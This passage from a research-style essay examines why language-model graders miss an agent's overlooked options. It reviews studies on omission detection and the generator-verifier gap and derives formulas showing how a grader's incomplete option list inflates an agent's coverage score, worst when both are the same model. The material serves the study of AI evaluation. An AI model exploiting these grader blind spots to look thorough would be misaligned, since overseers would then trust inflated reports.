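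According to the researchers, graders miss omissions more often because nothing in the note prompts them to check for the missing fact. If a note gives the wrong dose, the grader can compare that phrase with the transcript, but if it leaves out an allergy, there is no phrase to compare. The grader has to start from the transcript and check whether the note includes each fact. Instructing it more sternly to look for gaps doesn't give it those facts. Graders that listed the facts first and then checked them did detect more omissions.

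These tests may understate what prompts can do, because the graders ran without any reasoning before they answered. One prompt from an earlier GEPA search told the grader to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one, which is hard to do without room to write. Its paired discrimination on omissions was 0.546 without reasoning and 0.669 with it. So the search may have found a good strategy and then scored it under conditions where it could not work. Reasoning also raised the scores on added and altered facts, though, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not close. (Only 20 pairs with added or altered facts went into that comparison.)

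### Missing lines with the original alongside

Earlier evidence for this weakness comes from a much simpler task. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests (proposed code changes). A short program could solve the task perfectly by comparing the two versions line by line.

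The measure was F1, which is high only if a model names most of the missing lines and few others. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, averaging 71%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 70%, both with reasoning switched on. GPT-4o averaged 42%. The researchers also tested three models on texts with foreign lines inserted instead of lines deleted. These models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on pull requests. With deletions, they scored 30 to 74% on poems and 29 to 36% on pull requests.

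Observation 2 can't explain this, because the original document is a complete coverage certificate. Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the models process text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention. At each step, the model weighs the positions in its input and draws information from the most relevant ones. It can attend to the positions an inserted line occupies, but a deleted line leaves no positions to attend to.

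To test this, they marked each gap with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67% to 83%, Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 36% to 52%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would make the task easier for anyone. Markers also wouldn't work as a fix for graders, because whoever added them would already need to know what was missing.

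Few newer models have AbsenceBench scores. As of June 2026, the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the 14 from 2025. A benchmark tracker, Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, has May 2026 entries for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which uses code and scores 99% on poems and 100% on numbers but only 45% on pull requests. These scores would make sense if the code compares the two versions, but a tracker entry is weak evidence. Today's best models may well do much better on the original task. Models also seem to have a similar weakness with images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found that they often report seeing an essential part of an object that someone has edited out.

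### Evidence that the gap is not inevitable

The eight clinical graders all used one model from the GPT family. When the researchers ran two of the same prompts on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the asymmetry remained. Paired discrimination was 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts, but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. The better of the two Gemini graders was still somewhat useful on single notes. Over three runs, it flagged 19 to 20% of the notes with omissions and only 1 to 4% of the clean ones. None of the eight original graders came close to this. Reasoning may explain part of the improvement, because Gemini's could not be switched off completely.

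People may not share this asymmetry. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a 2025 experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. This is only a rough comparison, because the physicians' task was different and the paper's own study had no human reviewers. But Observation 2 applies to physicians as much as to models, so if physicians miss both kinds of error equally often, the logic of lists can't by itself explain why models do so much worse on omissions. Perhaps physicians start with an idea of what a good reply should contain and notice when part of it is missing. A grader that knew a field well enough could in principle do the same with options.

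### When the missing item is written nowhere

Most of these tests gave the model the missing item. The poem test included the original poem, which contained the deleted line, and the spelling-rule task supplied all 15 words. The word-meaning task is closer to grading an agent's options, because the model had to produce the missing words from its own knowledge. But the valid answers were in a database, and they did not have to be feasible or worth someone's time, as an agent's options do.

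The tests also compared flawed cases with complete ones, but complete sets of options may be rare. People in Siebert and Keeney's study identified less than half of their desirable alternatives. If agents are similar, a grader that called every list incomplete would have a perfect detection rate and usually be right, without naming any option the agent missed. When graders judge options, recall on missed options (the share of the agent's omissions that the grader names) is therefore a more useful measure than the detection rate.

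A clinical grader that goes through the transcript fact by fact will come to the patient's penicillin allergy. But a grader could read every page of the launch agent's files just as carefully and still miss the partial launch, because the files never mention it.

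## The gap between proposing options and judging them

If you asked a grader whether the launch agent could have done a partial launch, the grader would probably give a sensible answer. It could check which regions the product was due to launch in and how many components were already in stock. But if you asked the same grader what the agent had overlooked, it might never mention a partial launch. This is an example of the generator–verifier gap, the difference between how well a model judges a candidate and how well it produces one.

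### Facts, puzzles and taste

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. A model might confirm that Paris is the capital of France but give the wrong city when asked for the capital. A computational gap appears in problems where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. An aesthetic gap is the difference between appreciating good work and producing it, as when people admire Shakespeare's writing but can't match it. Aesthetic gaps are the hardest to study because nobody has an objective measure of quality.

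The computational gap between proposing and judging can be extremely wide. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, it scored a valid route above an invalid one 99% of the time but failed to produce a single valid route itself.

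This is surprising because the model's verdicts came from the same probabilities it uses to write. The score of a route $y$ was

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of the model writing that route before and after training, and $\beta$ is a constant. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can become a perfect judge on this measure without becoming a useful producer. Suppose training doubles the probability of every valid route and makes no invalid route more likely. Every valid route now outscores every invalid one. But if the model used to write a valid route once in a billion attempts, it now does so twice in a billion.

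To find out how gaps between stating and verifying facts arise, Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, using ten paraphrases of each. During training, they tested whether each model could state a fact and whether it could verify it by accepting the right answer and rejecting a wrong one. Every model learned to verify facts first, and for a while could do so well above chance while almost never stating them. The gap usually closed with more training, but it persisted throughout in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models.

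The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models soon lost much of their ability to produce the invented facts, but their ability to verify them faded more slowly. When the researchers instead rewrote the training sentences with a new answer, the models produced only the new answer but still accepted the old one too.

Larger commercial models show a similar pattern with real facts. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash answered questions about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could neither produce nor verify answers about the most obscure facts, could only verify answers about better-known ones, and could do both for the best-known ones. With lottery numbers, they never fully reached the point of doing both.

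If options behave like facts, a grader will have no trouble proposing or recognising a launch delay or air freight, which must appear in thousands of accounts of late components. It could easily recognise a less common response, such as a contract clause that lets a customer take delivery in stages, without ever proposing it. It might also accept a freight service that has since closed, just as the models kept accepting superseded answers. However, the study tested only single facts, and an option usually involves more than one.

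### Proposing, recognising and valuing an option

A grader looking for omissions has to propose an option, recognise whether it is feasible and new, and judge whether it was worth considering. The gap between proposing and judging can be larger for some of these judgements than for others.

Proposing options is partly recall. A grader can propose air freight because other companies have used it. But suppose the best response was to fly in enough components for the main customer and delay everyone else. To propose that, the grader has to combine two familiar responses with the size of one customer's order. This is more like search than recall, because there are many possible combinations and most are useless.

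Judging whether an option is feasible is mostly a matter of fact, such as whether the company can ship to one region before another. Judging whether it is new is usually easy too, because the grader only has to compare it with what the agent weighed. Judging whether a scientific idea is novel is a much bigger job, because the idea has to be new to the whole literature. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a benchmark for that task.

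Judging an option's worth is closest to aesthetic judgment. The agent took air freight, so nobody will observe what would have happened if it had renegotiated the date. People can estimate the value of renegotiating, but they have nothing to check the estimate against.

Some evidence suggests that models can propose a general direction more easily than a specific plan. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. Taken together, the proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the papers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that these were mostly weaker ideas rather than good ones that researchers had missed.

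A grader with the same weakness might write that the agent "should have explored options involving the customer". That is only a general direction, like the "energy conservation" that the Supreme Court found too vague in *Vermont Yankee*. If the grader named a specific option, such as asking the main customer to accept delivery two weeks later, other people could check whether the agent should have considered it.

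### Listing answers and judging them one at a time

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* measured both proposing and judging on the same items. In the task with 15 words and a spelling rule, the model either listed every word that satisfied the rule or judged one word at a time, answering yes or no.

The researchers scored both versions with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that the model gives). If $L$ is the model's list and $S^*$ is the full set of right answers, then

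$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|L \cap S^*|}{|L| + |S^*|}.$$

Suppose a grader lists four responses to the late component, and three of them are among the six worthwhile ones. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 is 0.60. It could get perfect recall by listing 30 responses that include all six, but its F1 would fall to 0.33.

In a third version of the task, the model wrote the rule as a short program, which the researchers ran on the 15 words.

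| Model | F1, judging one word at a time | F1, listing the words | F1, writing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.599 | 0.259 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.657 | 0.405 | 0.978 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.761 | 0.475 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.769 | 0.483 | not tested |

Larger models are better at both listing and judging, so the gap between the two hardly changes from 14B to 72B. The last column shows that the models understood the rule. They could state it almost perfectly but still failed to write out the words it specified.

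Part of the gap comes from having to write a list. When the smallest model listed words, 42% of what it wrote wasn't among the 15. The researchers therefore tried a form with a checkbox for every word, so the model couldn't leave any out and didn't have to decide when to stop. This raised the 14B model's F1 from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below the 0.76 it reached by judging. Rewording the request didn't close the gap either.

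The gap also doesn't seem to arise because developers train chat models to give short answers, which could make them stop listing too soon. A version of the 7B model without that training did no better. It listed 8.5 words on average where about five were right, so it was choosing the wrong words.

These results leave out the hardest part of finding an omission, because the model could see every candidate. In the word-meaning task, where the models had to think of the words themselves, the 3B model recalled 23% of the words in WordNet and the 72B model 58%. The F1 gap was also much larger in this task, at 0.60 for the 72B model. Synonyms missing from WordNet may exaggerate that gap, but they can't inflate recall.

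### What reasoning changes

All of those models answered without reasoning first. When the researchers let two stronger models reason, the gap on the spelling task nearly vanished. GPT-5.1's F1 for listing rose from 0.67 to 0.98, almost as high as its score for judging. A model that reasons first can apply the rule to each word in turn, which turns listing into a series of judgments.

The researchers also tested reasoning on a task without such a rule. The models read a description of what a program should do and wrote a test suite, a set of checks that should pass every correct program and fail every incorrect one. For comparison, the models judged individual programs directly.

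| Task | Model | Gap in F1 without reasoning | Gap in F1 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling rule | GPT-5.1 | 0.259 | 0.008 |
| Spelling rule | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| Test suites | GPT-5.1 | 0.309 | 0.441 |
| Test suites | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.274 | 0.096 |

On test suites, reasoning clearly helped Claude Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's gap seems to have grown, but the uncertainty is too large to say reasoning made it worse. Both models used a low reasoning setting on only 80 problems, and newer models may do better. The researchers didn't test reasoning on the word-meaning task, which would have been more informative about options.

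An option belongs in the worthwhile set if it is available, distinct and worth weighing, but no program can apply that rule, and there is no list of candidates to apply it to. So a grader can't avoid the gap by stating the rule, the way the Qwen models did, and it can't reason through every candidate, as it can with 15 words.

Reasoning could still help a grader search more systematically. It might work through questions about what the supplier could do, then the engineers, then the customer, and so reach the renegotiated date. That seems likely to work better than listing the first options it generates, but nobody can say in advance which questions will cover all the worthwhile options.

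Most of the Qwen models' test suites required the wrong results and so rejected correct programs, and some required behaviour that the description never mentioned. A grader could similarly decide that every option must ship the product on the original date. It would then never consider a partial launch or agreeing a new date with the customer, however carefully it reasoned.

### Whether judging is easier in open-ended work

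Most decisions, unlike spelling rules, don't have right answers. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that judging is easier than creating in open-ended work too. A model writing a good story has to search a vast space of possible stories for one that is both compelling and original, while a model judging two finished stories only has to compare them.

They tested this by having a model write several stories, compare them in pairs and choose the best. With GPT-5.2 as the outside judge, the chosen story beat a single attempt more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. They then used the smaller model's own comparisons, made under a growing list of criteria, to train it. Human readers preferred the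 trained model's writing to the original's 70.5% of the time, so the comparisons must have contained useful information about quality.

But this isn't quite evidence that models judge better than they create. The researchers' definition of a gap is

$$E[\text{quality of the chosen story}] - E[\text{quality of a single story}] > 0.$$

A model that chose at random would score zero, so any model that chooses better than chance has a gap by this definition. Such a model could still be a poor or mediocre judge, and it could even be a fairly good writer. The story it chooses is also always one it was able to write. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* had models judge their own pooled lists, but this did not close the gap.

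Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, explain why judging can be the harder task. If a question has only one right answer, a model that can produce it can also judge any other answer by comparing the two. When there are many right answers, producing one gets easier, just as a bigger dartboard is easier to hit. If one in ten possible answers is valid, random guessing takes ten attempts on average. A judge, meanwhile, may have to decide about answers near the edge of the board. For example, anyone can draw two networks with different structures by giving one of them an extra link, but it can be very hard to tell whether two large, tangled networks have the same structure. (More right answers don't always make judging harder. There are infinitely many odd numbers, and they are easy to check.)

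On two sets of exam questions, Chandak and colleagues found that models were about as accurate at verifying answers as at producing them. Their verification test was strict, because a model got credit for a question only if it accepted the right answer and rejected every wrong one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will be good at judging answers it can't produce.

The dartboard argument is more encouraging for the agent than for the grader. An agent needs good options, and any of them will do. A grader needs the particular ones that the agent missed. Suppose one in ten of the grader's ideas is worthwhile, and each of the six responses to the late component is equally likely to come up. Any given response then comes up once in 60 ideas. On average, the grader needs ten ideas to reach a worthwhile response, but 20 to reach one that the agent omitted. To find all three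 omissions, it needs

$$\frac{60}{3} + \frac{60}{2} + \frac{60}{1} = 110$$

ideas. In practice it would probably need more, because some responses come to mind less readily than others, and the agent has already taken the obvious ones.

Both sides can be right about options. When there are many good answers, it is easy to propose a sensible one, but it may still be hard to propose one the agent missed. A grader can reliably reject absurd suggestions and still be unreliable on borderline ones, and the omission count depends on those borderline judgments.

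### Judging worth once an option is named

If a grader were reliable at judging options, people could make up for its lack of ideas by supplying the options themselves. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgment on research proposals. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then tested whether models could predict which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

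The researchers often disagreed. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals, and 68% among the judgments they were strongly confident in after discussion. The final test kept only confident judgments where the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77%.

On these relatively clear cases, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Nearly all the other models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

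Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. This could matter for judging an agent's options, which all respond to the same problem. If the problem is "the component will be late", a grader with this bias might overrate finding a second supplier, which addresses the delay directly, and underrate agreeing a new date with the customer, which makes the delay matter less.

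Other long tasks seem to involve similar difficulties. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested how well 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, choose what to do at decision points in engineering and research work. Their average accuracy on its four sets of questions was 58%, 51%, 51% and 36%. The two engineering sets had the highest and lowest scores, so the difficulty isn't confined to research.

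A grader has a somewhat easier job than these models because it only has to decide whether an omitted option deserved attention, not which of two promising options is better. Many business options are also easier to assess than a research idea, because someone can get a quote or look up a delivery time. But a grader may be too generous towards omitted options. When Chandak and colleagues had two strong models judge exam answers without a reference answer, more than 80% of the models' errors came from accepting wrong answers. A grader with the same tendency would fault agents for omitting options that weren't worth considering.

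### When a named candidate is easy to check

The gap is most useful when a candidate is hard to find but experts can check it once they have it. A good example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand attacks from quantum computers. Digital signatures confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology was considering HAWK as a standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

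On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced an attack that its researchers had found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. The attack significantly weakens HAWK, cutting its effective key strength in half according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. No system in production was affected.

Reviewers had looked for weaknesses for two years without proposing this attack, but now that someone has written it down, other cryptographers can check it. As with lists of options, the reviewers' failure to find a problem didn't show that there wasn't one. Even with a strong model, the search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to The Next Web.

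HAWK also shows that a model can sometimes propose what experts have missed, so a model grader might too. But mathematicians can check an attack much more conclusively than anyone can check whether a company should have renegotiated a delivery date.

If a logistics manager suggests that date to the grader, the grader can look in the case file for evidence that the customer would have agreed, and compare the likely cost with that of air freight. The grader may do this well even if it would never have thought of renegotiating, but its skill at judging options doesn't help if nobody suggests the date.

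## How the grader's own option list limits its score

If nobody suggests the renegotiated date, the grader scores the launch agent as though that option didn't exist. The agent considered three of the six worthwhile responses, so its true coverage is 3/6. But the grader generates only one of the three it missed, the partial launch, so it reports 3/4. A grader that missed the same three responses as the agent would report 3/3.

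### The size of the error

Let $c$ be the agent's true coverage and $m$ the grader's recall on missed options, which is the share of the agent's omissions that the grader names. Assume for now that the grader recognises every worthwhile option the agent considered and adds no worthless ones. As a share of the worthwhile set, its list then contains $c$ from the agent and another $(1-c)m$ of its own, so it reports a coverage of

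$$\hat{c} = \frac{c}{c + (1-c)\,m}.$$

In the example, $c$ is 1/2 and $m$ is 1/3, which gives 3/4. Other values give these reported scores:

| Grader's recall on missed options | True coverage 25% | True coverage 50% | True coverage 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 67% | 33% | 60% | 82% |
| 33% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A grader that can't name any omissions gives every agent full marks, however little the agent considered.

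The score also depends on which options the agent considered. Suppose another agent weighs a delay, the substitute part and the renegotiated date. The same grader can add air freight, the second supplier and the partial launch, so it reports 3/6. Both agents considered three of the six options, but the one with the less obvious ideas gets 50% while the other gets 75%.

Adding worthless options lowers the score instead. If the grader adds the partial launch and two options that weren't worth weighing, it reports 3/6 for the first agent, which is correct only by accident. So a grader's coverage scores can agree with an expert's even when it has found the wrong omissions. Checking the omissions it lists would reveal this.

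### Why overall recall is the wrong measure

A developer with a complete list of worthwhile options could test a grader by measuring how many of them it names. This overall recall can be misleading. Suppose the agent covered half of the worthwhile set, and the grader names 90% of the options the agent considered and 30% of those it missed. The grader's overall recall is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6,$$

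but it finds only 30% of the omissions. The 90% is easy to achieve because those options are in the text the grader reads. A grader that copied out the agent's list and added nothing would have an overall recall of 50%.

If $a$ is the grader's recall on the options the agent considered, then

$$\frac{\hat{c}}{1-\hat{c}} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{a}{m}.$$

Here $a/m$ is 3, so even odds become three to one, and the grader reports 75%. A grader that named 60% of both kinds of option would have the same overall recall but report the correct 50%. On average, options missing from the grader's list distort the coverage score mainly when the agent missed the same ones, so the effect depends on how complete lists of options usually are and how much they overlap.

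### How many options people think of

*Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes a series of experiments at the University of Oklahoma. In one, students had unlimited time to suggest ways to ease the university's parking shortage. Nobody had a list of every good solution, so the researchers pooled the students' suggestions, grouped minor variations together and collected ratings of the results. The pool gave only a lower bound on the number of good solutions, because more students would have added more ideas.

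The typical student made 11 suggestions, two or three of which were good, meaning they scored above 45 when the best suggestion scored 100. The pool contained 25 good ones. Only 7% of the students thought of the best one, improving the local trolley and transit services. A high-rise car park came second with 77.5 points, and 63% suggested it, probably because the student newspaper was giving the idea a lot of publicity.

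How much these omissions matter depends on how many suggestions the university could adopt. The ten best were worth 616 points in total. The average student thought of about 85 points' worth, or 14%, calculated by weighting each suggestion's points by the share of students who thought of it. That is a large loss if the university could adopt all ten, but a smaller one if it could adopt only one, because most students already had an option worth 77.5 out of 100.

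Paying students up to a dollar for each good suggestion made no noticeable difference, and paying 50 cents for any suggestion helped only a little. The students also underestimated how much they had missed, typically guessing that about three good solutions remained when there were more than 20. Gettys compares this to high blood pressure, which the patient doesn't notice. A grader's report that it has run out of options may be just as unreliable.

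The evidence on expertise is mixed. In Gettys's account, expert car mechanics listed no more possible causes of a breakdown than other people did, about 3.4 each from pools that averaged 17.8. But Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, found that 12 graduate students in psychology did far better than earlier participants when they suggested how their own department could attract and keep good students. They averaged 30 ideas each, and the best of them came close to the quality of the whole pool. (The pool came from the same 12 people, which flatters them.)

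To test whether this was due to expertise, the researchers gave the graduate students a problem outside their expertise: how a foreign student with no money and no right to work could get by. The graduate students still produced more distinct ideas than a group of undergraduates, averaging 8.0 against 4.9. They also scored nearly twice as high on a test of naming unusual uses for everyday objects. Engelmann and Gettys therefore attribute most of the difference to general skill at producing ideas, and leave the effect of expertise open. Siebert (2016), in *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, found that experience improved the quality of people's alternatives, and that prompting people with their own objectives helped both novices and those with experience.

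Siebert and Keeney found that people do not reliably think of their best options first. The alternatives that their decision makers overlooked were, on average, as good as the ones they identified.

### How good and how varied models' options are

Models write good individual options. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, evaluators compared alternatives written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3.5 122B and people. Each model's compromises won 57 to 58% of their comparisons overall, while the human ones won 29%. Among reframed alternatives, GPT-5's won 68% and the human ones won 24%. The models' lead was less consistent on feasibility, where GPT-5's reframings won about as often as the human ones (44% against 43%) and Qwen's won less often (34%).

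A grader might therefore propose options that sound clever but don't work. But the study asked for one compromise and one reframing at a time, so it can't show how many good options a model would leave out of a full list. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* tested lists, but it measured how often they included a reference product, not how many good products they left out. In two of its tests, GPT-5.4's lists included a reference product for 81% and 65% of the requests. These results may not apply to options such as renegotiating a delivery date, which don't have names and reviews as products do.

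It is also hard to establish whether two models would miss the same options. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured how closely the lists matched, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In their best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, most responses compared time to a river.

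*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the overlap, because two responses to the same request share a topic and a style even if their ideas differ. Pairs of responses with different ideas already had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Some of the effect remained, since pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs did.

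They also counted ideas directly, which is closer to what a grader needs. About 80% of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models compared time to a river, but there were 37 different comparisons. Most of the rare ones, 26 of the 37, appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. This suggests asking a grader for a long list of omissions, because the agent probably had the grader's first idea too.

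Asking for originality may help less. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests to discourage clichés, the most common idea appeared less often, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel while different models' ideas stayed similar to one another. According to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), making a model's word choices more random doesn't make its ideas as diverse as people's.

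For a comparison with people, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used 390 requests in 13 languages that human volunteers had also answered:

| Who wrote the two responses | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

All 23 models were open, many of them were small, and each request had only about three human answers. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones. Cutting every answer to the same length barely changed the gap between one model and several people, but the researchers didn't run that check on different models.

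This evidence suggests that the gaps in two models' lists are probably related, but it doesn't measure how often a grader thinks of options the agent missed. Two graders could describe air freight in almost identical words, and still only one of them might think of the substitute part.

### Graders that can't answer the question themselves

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how a grader's own knowledge affects its verdicts. The researchers collected 1,200 responses from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. Financial analysts labelled each response correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the roughly 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then acted as graders, either marking one response at a time or picking the better of two, exactly one of which was correct.

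The graders had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate the questions each grader got right from those it got wrong. The table shows the graders' agreement with the analysts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Grader | One response, grader knew the answer | One response, grader didn't | Two responses, grader knew the answer | Two responses, grader didn't |
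|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Three of the five graders were much less reliable on questions they couldn't answer. The two weakest graders each lack this gap in one format, apparently because they graded poorly whether or not they knew the answer. The questions graders couldn't answer may also have been harder to grade, but that can't be the main reason for GPT-4o's gap. Once it had a correct answer to compare with, its agreement on pairs was 0.80 for questions it couldn't answer on its own and 0.86 for those it could.

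In another version, the graders wrote their own answers and marked against those. On pairs, GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78 where its answer was right. Where its answer was wrong, agreement was only 0.14, compared with 0.28 without the answer. (That fall is within the margin of error, and when marking single responses most graders did slightly better with their own answers, even wrong ones.)

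A grader can write out a list of options and check the agent against it, which should work well if the list is good. But if renegotiation, for example, isn't on the list, the grader has no reason to mark the agent down for leaving it out.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Each of these questions had one right answer, and a grader that knew it could mark any response. But knowing about air freight doesn't help a grader notice that the partial launch is missing. A grader could even pick the best option for handling the late component and still be unable to name half of the others. On the other hand, it may be a good judge of options it would never have proposed. So the finding probably overstates how hard it is to judge the options on the agent's list and understates how hard it is to find the missing ones.

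### When the grader is stronger than the agent

A stronger grader should know of options that the agent missed through ignorance. Larger models recalled more of the valid words in the word-meaning task, but even the largest Qwen model missed many.

A generally stronger model may not produce a better list of options for a particular decision. Of six models in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, GPT-5 was the most likely to list a reference product for car requests and Claude for headphone requests, but Llama-70B, a generally weaker model, was the most likely to do so for laptop requests. These differences may be partly due to chance, but a developer who wants a grader for logistics decisions would still do better to compare models' lists of logistics options than to pick the top model in a general ranking.

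A stronger grader may also set too high a standard. It might be able to redesign the product around a substitute part in two days, when the agent and its engineers would have needed six weeks. The grader should count only options that were available to the agent.

### When both are the same model

Using one model as both agent and grader is convenient, but it makes them more likely to miss the same responses, even if the grader starts afresh and sees none of the agent's reasoning. Suppose three of the six responses are familiar to the model, and it produces each of them in 90% of runs and each of the other three in 10%. A run then produces three of the six on average, so the agent's coverage and the grader's unaided recall both average 50%.

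The agent's omissions are mostly the obscure options. On average it misses 0.3 of the familiar ones and 2.7 of the obscure ones, and the grader names

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 2.7 \times 0.1 = 0.54$$

of them. Its recall on missed options is therefore $0.54/3$, or 18%. By the same arithmetic, it would name 82% of the options the agent considered. If it also credits everything on the agent's list, it reports a coverage of about 85%, when the true figure is 50%.

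The problem in this example arises because the grader is unlikely to list the same options that the agent is unlikely to list. The two runs are independent, so the grader isn't copying the agent. The 90% and 10% are invented, but Davey and colleagues found high similarity between responses from the same model, which suggests that real models also produce some options much more often than others.

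A grader that is the same model as the agent may also be too lenient about the options it does see. Krumdick and colleagues found that graders accepted their own incorrect responses more often than other models' incorrect responses.

### When the agent is stronger than the grader

If an agent has already considered every option on the grader's list, the grader can't identify any that are missing. Suppose one agent considers all six responses and another considers every one except renegotiation. A grader whose list omits renegotiation gives both of them 100%. It can still catch a weak agent that misses options on its list, but it can't distinguish between good agents that consider all of them.

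The grader may also fail to credit a good option that isn't on its own list. If it accepts all three options the agent weighed (a delay, the substitute part and the renegotiated date), it reports 3/6, as before. If it rejects the last two as unrealistic, it counts only the delay, out of the four options on its own list, and reports 1/4. Rejecting those two options therefore halves the agent's score.

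There is evidence that a grader could either accept or reject an option missing from its own list. Chandak and colleagues found that models grading without a reference answer are lenient, which suggests that a grader would tend to accept an unfamiliar option. But when Krumdick and colleagues gave graders a plausible but wrong reference answer, the graders rejected many correct responses, although they occasionally detected the mistake and overruled the reference. A grader that treats its incomplete list as the answer key could likewise reject valid options.

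Graders also seem less dependable on contested material. Jiang and colleagues found that models' ratings matched people's average ratings less well for responses on which people disagreed. An unconventional option is likely to be one of those. (Models in the moral study also chose human-written alternatives less often than people did, so an option's wording might count against it too.)

No known study tests how graders treat good options they wouldn't have proposed. Until one does, it seems safest to tell the grader that its list is incomplete and have it judge any option from the agent that isn't on the list by the evidence. If the option passes, the grader should add it to the list before calculating coverage.

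### More time, search tools and the agent's reasoning

A grader can add to the options it thinks of unaided by reading the agent's reasoning, working for longer or searching the web. The formulas above apply to whatever list it ends up with. How much longer that list gets depends on the kind of help.

The agent's reasoning can give the grader clues. For example, a remark that the main customer is relaxed about dates could lead the grader to the renegotiation the agent never considered. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), models that took turns adding to a shared chain of scientific ideas did better than any single model when the contributors were the strongest models available and the better ones contributed more, but a group of five models chosen from different companies did worse than the best individual model.

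But other people's ideas can also narrow the search. Gettys describes an experiment in which people had to guess what a place was. They knew it had unusual smells, visitors stayed only briefly, and it opened during business hours. People who first heard "bakery" suggested tended to guess restaurants and flower shops, while those who heard "dump" guessed chemical plants and sewage works. The bias almost disappeared among people who first managed to think of a place that fitted the facts for a different reason.

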